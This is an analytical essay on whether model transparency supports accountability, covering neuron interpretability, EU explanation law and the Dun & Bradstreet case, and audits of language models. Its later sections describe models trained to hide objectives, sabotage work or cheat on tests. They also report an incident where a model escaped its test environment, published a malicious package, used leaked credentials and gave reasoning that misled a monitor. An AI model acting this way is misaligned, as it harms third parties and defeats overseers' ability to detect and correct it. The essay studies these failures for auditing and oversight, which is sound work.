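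These reasons concern urgency, and they would apply even if full decomposition were possible but took longer than 18 months. Lindsey also keeps part of the older programme. The team continues basic research on how models think and generalize, now at several levels of abstraction, which is close to what Williams and colleagues recommend. The team also still uses its old tools, as in the May 2026 experiments on "green".

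### The case for going back to neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks researchers in the field became discouraged because they misread their own evidence. The argument is somewhat more credible because Cammarata helped produce that evidence, including the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition in 2020. In that circuit, a pattern for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, as though the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that no later neuron reads the stored combination, and that nobody seems to have published a second circuit of the same kind.

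The essay's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that later became standard, kept the size and training data the same, and now finds 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that each neuron in a smaller network should pack in more unrelated patterns.

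According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars is responding to a V shape that both have. Whether the neuron has one meaning or two therefore depends on how people describe it, which is the question about content that Williams and colleagues raise.

The estimates are rougher for language models. In Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each end of its range counts as a separate case. Three years earlier, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected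 the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. For example, a generous judge would count "do it yourself" as one job with an offshoot, while a strict judge would count two jobs. The comparison with 1.7% also involves different models, tools and measures, so it can't show how much of the change comes from the networks themselves.

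In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and two colleagues (2026) followed with more careful measurements on a newer Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the neurons of the model's specialist sub-networks, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. An AI agent then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description reversed 73% of the damage caused by switching the neuron off, counting only damage that such a replacement could repair.

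The 73% is the more impressive figure because it comes from a test of what a neuron does for the model. Distinguishing the texts that activate a neuron most from random texts is much easier. The description "cars" would do well at that even if the neuron fired only for red cars. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders also applies to the 2.9%, since a small rise in prediction error can correspond to losing much of the benefit of training.

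Researchers outside Goodfire have reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features learned by sparse autoencoders. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. If the finding holds up, the sparse autoencoder and its imperfect copies of the model's activations may often be unnecessary.

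Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, explain part of why neurons seem to respond to unrelated things by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what activates it. For example, one neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 activates on a question about password-cracking software and on a question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so a circuit can be large even if its neurons are readable.

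The neurons may also be free of superposition even if other parts of the network are not. Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which has fewer entries than a layer has neurons. Linda Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like superposition probably exists in this stream, where space is short, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. Sparse autoencoders would then still be useful for studying the stream. Older image models may differ. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did.

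Other critics accept the measurements but question how far they generalize. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that results like Goodfire's depend on the texts researchers choose to study. People want to look inside models largely because models may behave unexpectedly in untested situations, and a description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail there. Tigges and colleagues partly answer this objection. They used their descriptions to write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This shows that the descriptions hold beyond the texts that produced them, though only for the kinds of text already known to activate the neuron.

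According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are estimates of different things. Cammarata counts neurons that have a short description. Someone could have a description of every neuron in a model and still not know how millions of them combine to produce one answer, just as a reader can know every line of a scorecard and still be wrong about who gets a loan.

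## What accountability requires, and which kind of understanding serves it

The amount of understanding that accountability requires depends on what accountability is and who is asking for it. Someone who only wants to challenge one loan refusal, for example, may not need to know the lender's whole rule.

### An actor and a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration professor Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum that can question and judge it, with possible consequences for the actor. He traces the idea to 1085, when William I made England's property holders report what they owned, though now citizens hold the authorities to account.

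When a rejected applicant sues the lender, the lender is the actor and the court is the forum. The lender explains to the court how it reached the decision and why it thinks the decision was proper. The judge can question whether the information is adequate or whether the conduct was legitimate, and a ruling against the lender may cost it money.

Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, though some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough. His reason is that an actor that can't face any consequences is only providing information. The consequences don't have to be punishments or come from the forum itself. In many countries an ombudsman can't impose penalties but can still get people redress, and bad publicity can end a career.

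Lepri and colleagues define accountability as accepting responsibility for actions and decisions. A lender could meet this definition by announcing that its managing director takes responsibility for every automated refusal. Bovens would not call this accountability in the narrow sense if applicants could not question the director and the director could not face consequences. Bovens treats such a sense of responsibility as a broader use of the word "accountability". People use it as praise, and it is hard to check because they disagree about what responsible behaviour is.

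However, Bovens's definition assumes that the forum knows who the actor is. If one company builds a model, a lender buys it and a loan officer follows its advice, each can blame the others. Lepri and colleagues ask for clarity about who is responsible, which someone has to settle before a forum can question anyone. Neither definition requires a remedy for the applicant, so a court could fine the lender and still leave her without a loan.

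Accountability requires more than disclosure. A lender that publishes its scorecard but ignores every letter about it has informed the public without answering to anyone. Bovens considers open government and freedom of information important for accountability because they can give a forum the information it needs, but a particular forum still has to examine that information.

### From transparency to accountability

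Lepri and colleagues describe transparency as a possible mechanism for accountability without setting out the steps between the two. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. Accountability needs an account that the forum can test.
2. Where a model shaped the decision, that account must say why the model gave its output.
3. Giving or testing such an account requires understanding the model.
4. Transparency supplies that understanding.

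If the first three claims are true, no forum can hold anyone accountable for the output of a model that nobody understands. If the fourth is also true, transparency is the remedy.

Some laws make an actor liable regardless of its reasons, so a forum may not always need to know why a model gave its output. Only experiments can show whether people who see inside a model understand it well enough to judge it. The other two claims are that a forum needs an account it can test, and that giving or testing such an account requires understanding the model. An Austrian dispute over a phone contract is a good test of both.

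### A refusal over ten euros a month

In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company still told CK nothing new, but the City Council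 of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, declined to do so because it considered that the company had met its obligations.

"Equal weighting" reveals very little. The lender with 100, 99 and 99 points could fairly describe its weights the same way, yet it never lends to anyone without the required income. The phrase also leaves out which answers earn points and how many points CK got.

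CK then brought an action of her own before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list contained:

- the personal data that the company had processed, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she had received for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value

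For the scorecard, these would be the applicant's three facts, the sum 2a + b + c, her points on each line and thresholds such as 30,000. She could then redo the whole calculation, which Lipton calls simulatability. But the list did not include the operator's cutoff score for refusing customers, so CK could have reproduced her score without learning whether it fell below the cutoff.

The expert also said that the company would have to give CK a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's information. She had good reason to check it, because the information she received showed very good credit standing, while she had actually been profiled as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court noted that her right would be useless if a company could respond with incorrect information.

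The case is strong evidence that a forum needs an account it can test. Dun & Bradstreet gave an account, and a public authority accepted it, even though it seemed to contradict the assessment that had lost CK her contract. But accountability doesn't by definition require a testable account, since members of parliament hold a minister to account by asking questions even when they can't verify every answer. A forum that can't test an account still has some power over the actor, but it won't detect a false account unless the account contradicts something the forum already knows.

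### What the Court of Justice decided

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the regulation mentions explanation explicitly only in a recital, an introductory statement of purpose. Scholars therefore disagreed about whether people had a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the arguments. One side pointed out that recitals are not binding and that the binding articles concern a system's general logic. Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that the regulation's rights together require explanations in practice.

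The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court had decided in CK's favour. It found that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their case. The main purpose of this right is to let them express their view of an automated decision and contest it, two other rights they can't use properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court also compared translations of the word "meaningful". The word used means useful in the Dutch text, relevant in the Romanian and important in the Polish, and the Court decided that these meanings complement each other.

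A company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. It can't use its model's complexity as an excuse. The Court held that sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process would not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. However, the Vienna court could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

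This standard is quite different from the expert's list, which would have let CK simulate the model. The Court considers a formula inadequate on its own, at least if it is complex, so sending rejected applicants the weights of a neural network would not be enough. The lender's sum of three numbers probably isn't complex, so sending applicants the scorecard with their points filled in might well meet the standard.

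The words "actually applied" are as important as the demand for plain language. According to the Court, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it obtained the result of the actual profiling, and any difference between that result and the one it gave CK. Someone who fully understood the equal-weighting method would still have been wrong about why CK was refused if the operator had received a score from another method. To rule this out, a forum needs something close to what Creel calls run transparency, which is knowledge of what happened on one occasion. The same words also count against post-hoc explanations that only approximate a model, because they can give a reason that the model did not use.

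The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if disclosure would compromise a company's trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see.

The Vienna court had asked whether customers must receive enough information to verify that an explanation is accurate. The Court's answer requires a true explanation but doesn't include a duty to let the customer verify it. She may therefore understand the explanation but be unable to test it, and have to rely on an authority that has seen more information.

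### Which understanding for which question

Whether an account requires an understanding of the model depends on what the forum wants to know. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski makes a similar point in a passage quoted in BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation. A right to correct errors is useful only to people who can see the errors, and a right against discrimination only to people who can see which factors a decision used. The scorecard shows how the questions differ:

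| Task | What someone has to know | Answer for the scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Contest one refusal | A change that would have reversed it | "You would have got the loan with more than three years at your address." |
| Check whether a forbidden variable counts | The components | There is no line for sex. |
| Give a guarantee about every applicant | The whole model | Nobody without the required income gets a loan. |

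The lender can find out what would have reversed a refusal by changing one fact at a time and running the model again. This takes one run for each yes-or-no fact, so 20 facts take 20 runs, though the search is longer if no single change is enough. An employee who doesn't know how the model works can do this, and a court can check the answer by having an expert repeat the runs. For this task, giving or testing an account requires only access to the model that made the decision, not an understanding of how it works.

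Computer scientists call this kind of answer a counterfactual explanation. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives the example of telling an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had asked for $16,000 less. Such an explanation can be true but unhelpful. The applicant who earns 60,000 could have got the loan with either a clean record or a longer stay at one address. If her missed payments were recorded by mistake, she needs to hear about the record, but the lender could truthfully mention only the address.

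She might also mistake the explanation for a promise. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who assumes that a suggested change will still get her the loan when she is two years older, but it may not. An explanation based on the scorecard can mislead in the same way. If the applicant stays at her address for more than three years but her income falls to 28,000, she will have 1 point instead of 2, and the lender will refuse her again.

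A regulator can check for a forbidden variable such as sex by reading the lines of the scorecard. If no line mentions sex, changing only an applicant's sex can't alter the score. If one does, whether the lender has broken the law depends on what the law forbids. Suppose the lender with 4, 2 and 2 points and a cut-off of 6 gave its extra point to men instead of people with a phone contract. The point would still have no effect on decisions, so an auditor who switched the sex on every application would see no decisions change. But if the lender later lowered its cut-off to 5, men who met only the income condition would get loans, while women who met only that condition would not. A regulator who had read the lines could have prevented this.

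Knowing the components also lets people object to the reasons behind a decision. Lepri and colleagues report that some credit card companies lowered a customer's limit because other people who shopped at the same places had poor repayment records. A customer who learned this could object without knowing anything else about the model.

However, a permitted variable can stand in for a forbidden one, as a postcode can for race. Suppose that all applicants earn above 30,000 and that half of them have a clean record, regardless of their ethnic group or how long they have lived at their address. If 80% of one group and 40% of another have been at their address for more than three years, the lender will approve 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. This difference depends on facts about the applicants, so the forum would need their records as well as the scorecard to discover it.

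A guarantee about every applicant usually requires an understanding of the whole model. For example, showing that nobody without the required income gets a loan requires all the lines and the cut-off. But if the model adds up its lines, a single line that gives a point for a clean record is enough to guarantee that a clean record never causes anyone to be refused a loan. Testing examples can't establish either guarantee unless someone tests every combination, although a computer can sometimes prove a guarantee about a model that no person understands.

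Bovens's definition also requires the actor to justify its conduct. An applicant who earns 29,000 may understand why she was one point short and still ask why the threshold is 30,000, or why income is worth twice as many points as a clean record. The model contains these numbers but no reasons for them. To defend the points, the lender would have to cite its old loan records and explain how the training algorithm used them, so it helps to understand that algorithm. The lender would then have to argue that other people's loans are a fair basis for refusing her, which is a moral and legal argument rather than a fact about the model.

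### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation mainly concerns decisions that software makes by itself. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after looking at a model's score, the applicant may have to rely on Article 86 of the EU's AI Act instead. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation must come from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the lender.

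The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page limits this right to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right exists only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so CK would still have to use the GDPR.

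It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium), gave the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect, amending the Act to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The amendment doesn't mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter, and a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, explains that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since August.

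But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postpones Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. A lender could argue that its system won't be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly. The lender's argument is probably better, since Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed, but no court seems to have decided the point.

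The delay may be even longer for models already in use. Under the amended Act, the rules apply to operators of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the postponed date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private lender that kept its old scorecard might never have to explain it under Article 86.

BEUC wants official guidelines to interpret Article 86 in light of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. It proposes that consumers first ask the deployer for an explanation and then, if the explanation suggests a breach of the Act, complain to a market surveillance authority. In Bovens's terms, this would link the account to a forum that can investigate and impose consequences, which an explanation sent only to the customer would not do.

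BEUC also hopes that explanations will reveal biased data and a lack of proper validation. This may be too much to expect from an explanation of one decision. Both the GDPR and Article 86 use the word "meaningful", but only the GDPR mentions "the logic involved". An applicant can't tell from her own refusal that the lender approves 90% of one group and 70% of another.

### Transparent to whom?

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a "critical audience". They use Lepri and colleagues' definition of transparency, under which publishing code is not enough if the relevant audience can't understand it. They also doubt that guidelines alone are enough. The British government reviewed its most important policy models and called for better quality checks, but serious errors had occurred even though researchers had published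 guidelines for the proper use of models decades earlier.

A critical audience needs the interest and ability to question a model, while Bovens's forum needs the standing to judge the actor. The same people don't always have both. The City Council of Vienna had the power to enforce the ruling against Dun & Bradstreet, but it accepted what the company said. CK had good reason to question the assessment, but couldn't examine the formula or compel the company to reveal it. The Vienna court had the power and appointed an expert to supply the knowledge it lacked. Accountability seems to need both power and criticism, though different people can supply them.

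Current transparency practices seem to serve experts better than the people who use AI. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of the users thought these practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy when using AI, so different values explain little of this gap. Users were much less likely than the other two groups to believe that the information they wanted was available. Only 29% of users had heard of or used system cards, documents in which developers describe a system and its limitations, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers.

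The groups did differ in ways that fit their work. Builders were more likely than users to care about understanding how AI works, while policymakers gave higher ratings than the others to independent audits and information about training data. Builders' choices also depended on the task when they picked the three kinds of information they would find most useful in a hypothetical situation. When the situation involved judging a chatbot's answer, 56% included at least one item about governance, such as independent audits or privacy policies, compared with 77% when it involved choosing a model for a product.

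Many users also wanted a forum that could hold AI companies accountable. In a group discussion, several worried that present regulations were too weak to do this, and one asked, "Who is going to hold them responsible?" The survey concerned generative AI rather than credit decisions, and the researchers recruited many of the policymakers through their own contacts, so the exact percentages may not apply to banks and their customers. It also measured what information people wanted and thought they could get, not whether that information would help them challenge a decision.

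## Whether seeing inside a model helps people find its mistakes

The argument that transparency leads to accountability assumes that people who can see inside a model will understand it well enough to judge it. If so, they should be better than others at noticing the model's mistakes. Researchers have tested this with members of the public and, more recently, with specialists and AI agents auditing language models.

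### Pricing apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, in nearly every case, the same predicted price. Some were told that the model used two of these facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others that it used all eight. Half of each group also saw the model's coefficients, which are the weights it gave to the facts it used. Any difference in how people behaved therefore came from how the model was presented, not from its predictions.

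The two-variable model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then adjusts the total by a constant. It doesn't use the number of bedrooms, so the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model values it at $700,000 more than a one-bathroom apartment of the same size, and a careful person should lower that price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance. They measured how well people could guess the price the model would predict, how closely people followed its predictions on ordinary apartments, and how far they departed from a prediction that was badly wrong. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations and calculated from the published test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

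| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,250 | 750 | 1,000 | 800 |
| What was new | New York prices | Prices cut to a tenth | Own estimate before seeing the model | Warning about odd apartments for half the participants |
| Guessing the model's price (two visible coefficients, compared with the other presentations) | 0.88 better | 0.98 better | not measured | not measured |
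| Following the model (two visible coefficients, compared with eight hidden ones) | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference | not measured |
| Correcting the three-bathroom price (visible coefficients, compared with hidden ones) | 0.19 worse | 0.34 worse | no significant difference | 0.37 worse without the warning, no difference with it |

People who saw two coefficients were much better at simulating the model, as expected. But they didn't follow it more closely, even though most people would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting its price than by adjusting it. In three of the four experiments, seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting the large error. This effect is modest, but it is the opposite of what would support the argument. If people's answers follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.37 standard deviations means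 that about 60% of the time, a random person without the coefficients would correct the price by more than a random person with them.

The results were less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients gave estimates that differed from the model's price by about as much as those of people who didn't, but were further from the apartment's sale price. People who priced this apartment without a model came closer to the sale price than those who had one.

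### Why the coefficients got in the way

In the third experiment, people priced all twelve apartments before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. This let the researchers calculate the weight each person gave to its advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a model price of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved halfway toward the model's price, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same whether the model had two visible coefficients or eight hidden ones. The disadvantage in correcting errors also disappeared.

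One possible explanation is that people look more carefully at the apartment when they make their own estimate first. Another is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's price just before giving their own. Those who saw two coefficients guessed it most accurately, so when the model's price was far too high, their guess may have been too high as well. Anchoring explains the results less well for people who saw eight coefficients, because their guesses were the least accurate.

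The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients came back, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw the message, showing the coefficients made no difference for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the 0.16 gap was not statistically significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the coefficients probably overloaded people with information and distracted them from the odd layout.

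The warning is a simple remedy, but someone has to know which cases need it. In the experiment, it appeared only for the two apartments where the researchers knew the model was wrong. They suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, but it would sometimes raise false alarms, and people might learn to ignore it.

### Using a model and investigating one

The results don't show how experts or officials would perform. The participants were members of the public who earned between $1 and $2.50, the model was linear, and the task didn't involve judging anyone's conduct. An estate agent might have noticed at once that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is odd, whether or not the screen showed the model's coefficients.

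More importantly, the participants were using the model to price one apartment after another, whereas a court or an auditor would be looking for faults in it. The researchers did look for faults, and the coefficients helped them see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. They say that such detailed debugging would have been harder with a black box. The doctors and computer scientists who noticed the asthma term in the pneumonia model were also examining the model rather than deciding whether to admit a patient.

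The experiments are decent evidence against relying on a model's visibility to catch mistakes in everyday use. Seeing the scorecard next to each application may make a loan officer less likely to notice that a faulty data feed has recorded an income of 42,000 as 42. The experiments are much weaker evidence against giving the scorecard to an auditor, who has time to think about which applicants it would treat badly.

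### A blind audit for a hidden objective

Language models are harder to audit, because nobody can read one as they would read two coefficients. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams of specialists to find it. Three of the teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

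*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how the model acquired its objective. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

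An auditor who notices chocolate in a model's omelette recipe has found one effect of the model's underlying objective. Auditors have to discover the objective itself, which is to do whatever the model believes a reward model would score highly.

Four teams are too few to separate the value of their tools from skill and luck, and people can't repeat the task once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same task to AI agents in July 2025. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled many agents' findings succeeded in 42%. Anthropic had used this task while developing the agents, which may have inflated these rates. It reported that interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data were key to success.

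But the interpretability tool itself depended on the training data. It was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into learned features. The agents could succeed when researchers had trained the autoencoder on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when those documents were missing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may have worked as a complicated way of searching for incriminating text, and say that earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access". On this evidence, an auditor choosing between a developer's training data and a sparse autoencoder should probably take the data.

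### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried a tool that doesn't need those documents. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the language model. The first turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of text, and the second is trained to rebuild the list from that text alone. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt list, as it does for a sparse autoencoder, but here the information has to pass through words instead of a list of strengths. The trained versions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

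AI agents with this tool could find the hidden objective without access to the training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and applied the tool to the answer, and the output described adding chocolate as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the model's odd behaviors.

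Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the new tool didn't help them further. They did better than agents that could search all the training data but mostly looked in the wrong part.

The new tool's training doesn't require its descriptions to be true, and they sometimes contain false details, such as naming a king who doesn't appear in the passage. The tool also began as a copy of the audited model, so it already had some knowledge of the fictional study. An auditor who uses it is reading one opaque model's account of another. That account is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to decomposability, and the auditor has to confirm it by other means.

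### Audits with and without internal tools

Testing with only one hidden objective is narrow. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They instilled each behaviour by training on either examples of it or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

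The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It audited each model 16 times with each tool, and an audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, and did not look inside the model. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

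Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, success was three to four percentage points lower than with chat alone. One internal tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%. It made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

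Tools that look inside a model sometimes made a large difference in individual audits. When one model was secretly hostile to AI regulation, the auditing agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. However, two of the tools that didn't look inside the model found it in 15 of 16.

The agents also had trouble using the evidence their tools gave them. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder picked out learned features for the format of such problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Similarly, people in the apartment experiments had all the information they needed to see that the price was wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use their tools better. Their results also concern implanted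 behaviours, mainly in versions of one base model, and other models may be easier or harder to interpret.

People can also succeed without internal tools when a model makes little effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations with each of five models. Within two hours, the auditor identified the three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The automated summaries alone had exposed only one of them. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which auditors without internal access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Internal evidence may matter most when a model hides well.

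### What Anthropic's tools added in 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

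In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this in its first report and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

The researchers looked for signs of doubt inside the model. For 234 actions, the model explicitly called the environment simulated in its written reasoning. In 44 of these (19%), a natural language autoencoder described the environment as real. A second tool compared the model's activity with its usual activity before words such as "perhaps". It found a match at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

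Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That seems right, because Mythos 5 was looking at real websites, so a description such as "the network is real" could reflect what was on the page rather than what the model had concluded. It would help to know how often the tool produces the same description when a model is looking at a convincing fake.

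A second incident provides slightly better evidence because it includes a comparison. An internal research model often said that it would stop if its target were real, and then carried on. In 10 of 210 such answers, the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalizing. The researchers found no reliable sign of this in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But ten answers are not many, and a model arguing for continuing will naturally produce activity that looks like an argument for continuing.

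Experiments on the model's behaviour were more informative. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but with or without these signs, it went on to act outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns. It gave up that route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. These experiments require permission to rerun the model and edit its inputs, but they don't require understanding its parts.

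Reading the model's reasoning could even make the misconduct harder to detect. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions without access to the reasoning, but only about 1% when it had access. The reasoning's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. This reasoning was misleading, unlike the apartment coefficients, which were accurate but distracting.

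The investigation found no single cause in training, but it did identify a decision by Anthropic that mattered. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for stopping when it met a legitimate obstacle. The company released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the misconduct. This may be the assessment's most useful finding for accountability, because it concerns the company's conduct as well as the model's. Investigators reached it by examining the model's training history and comparing differently trained versions, without having to interpret activations.

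### A developer that investigates itself

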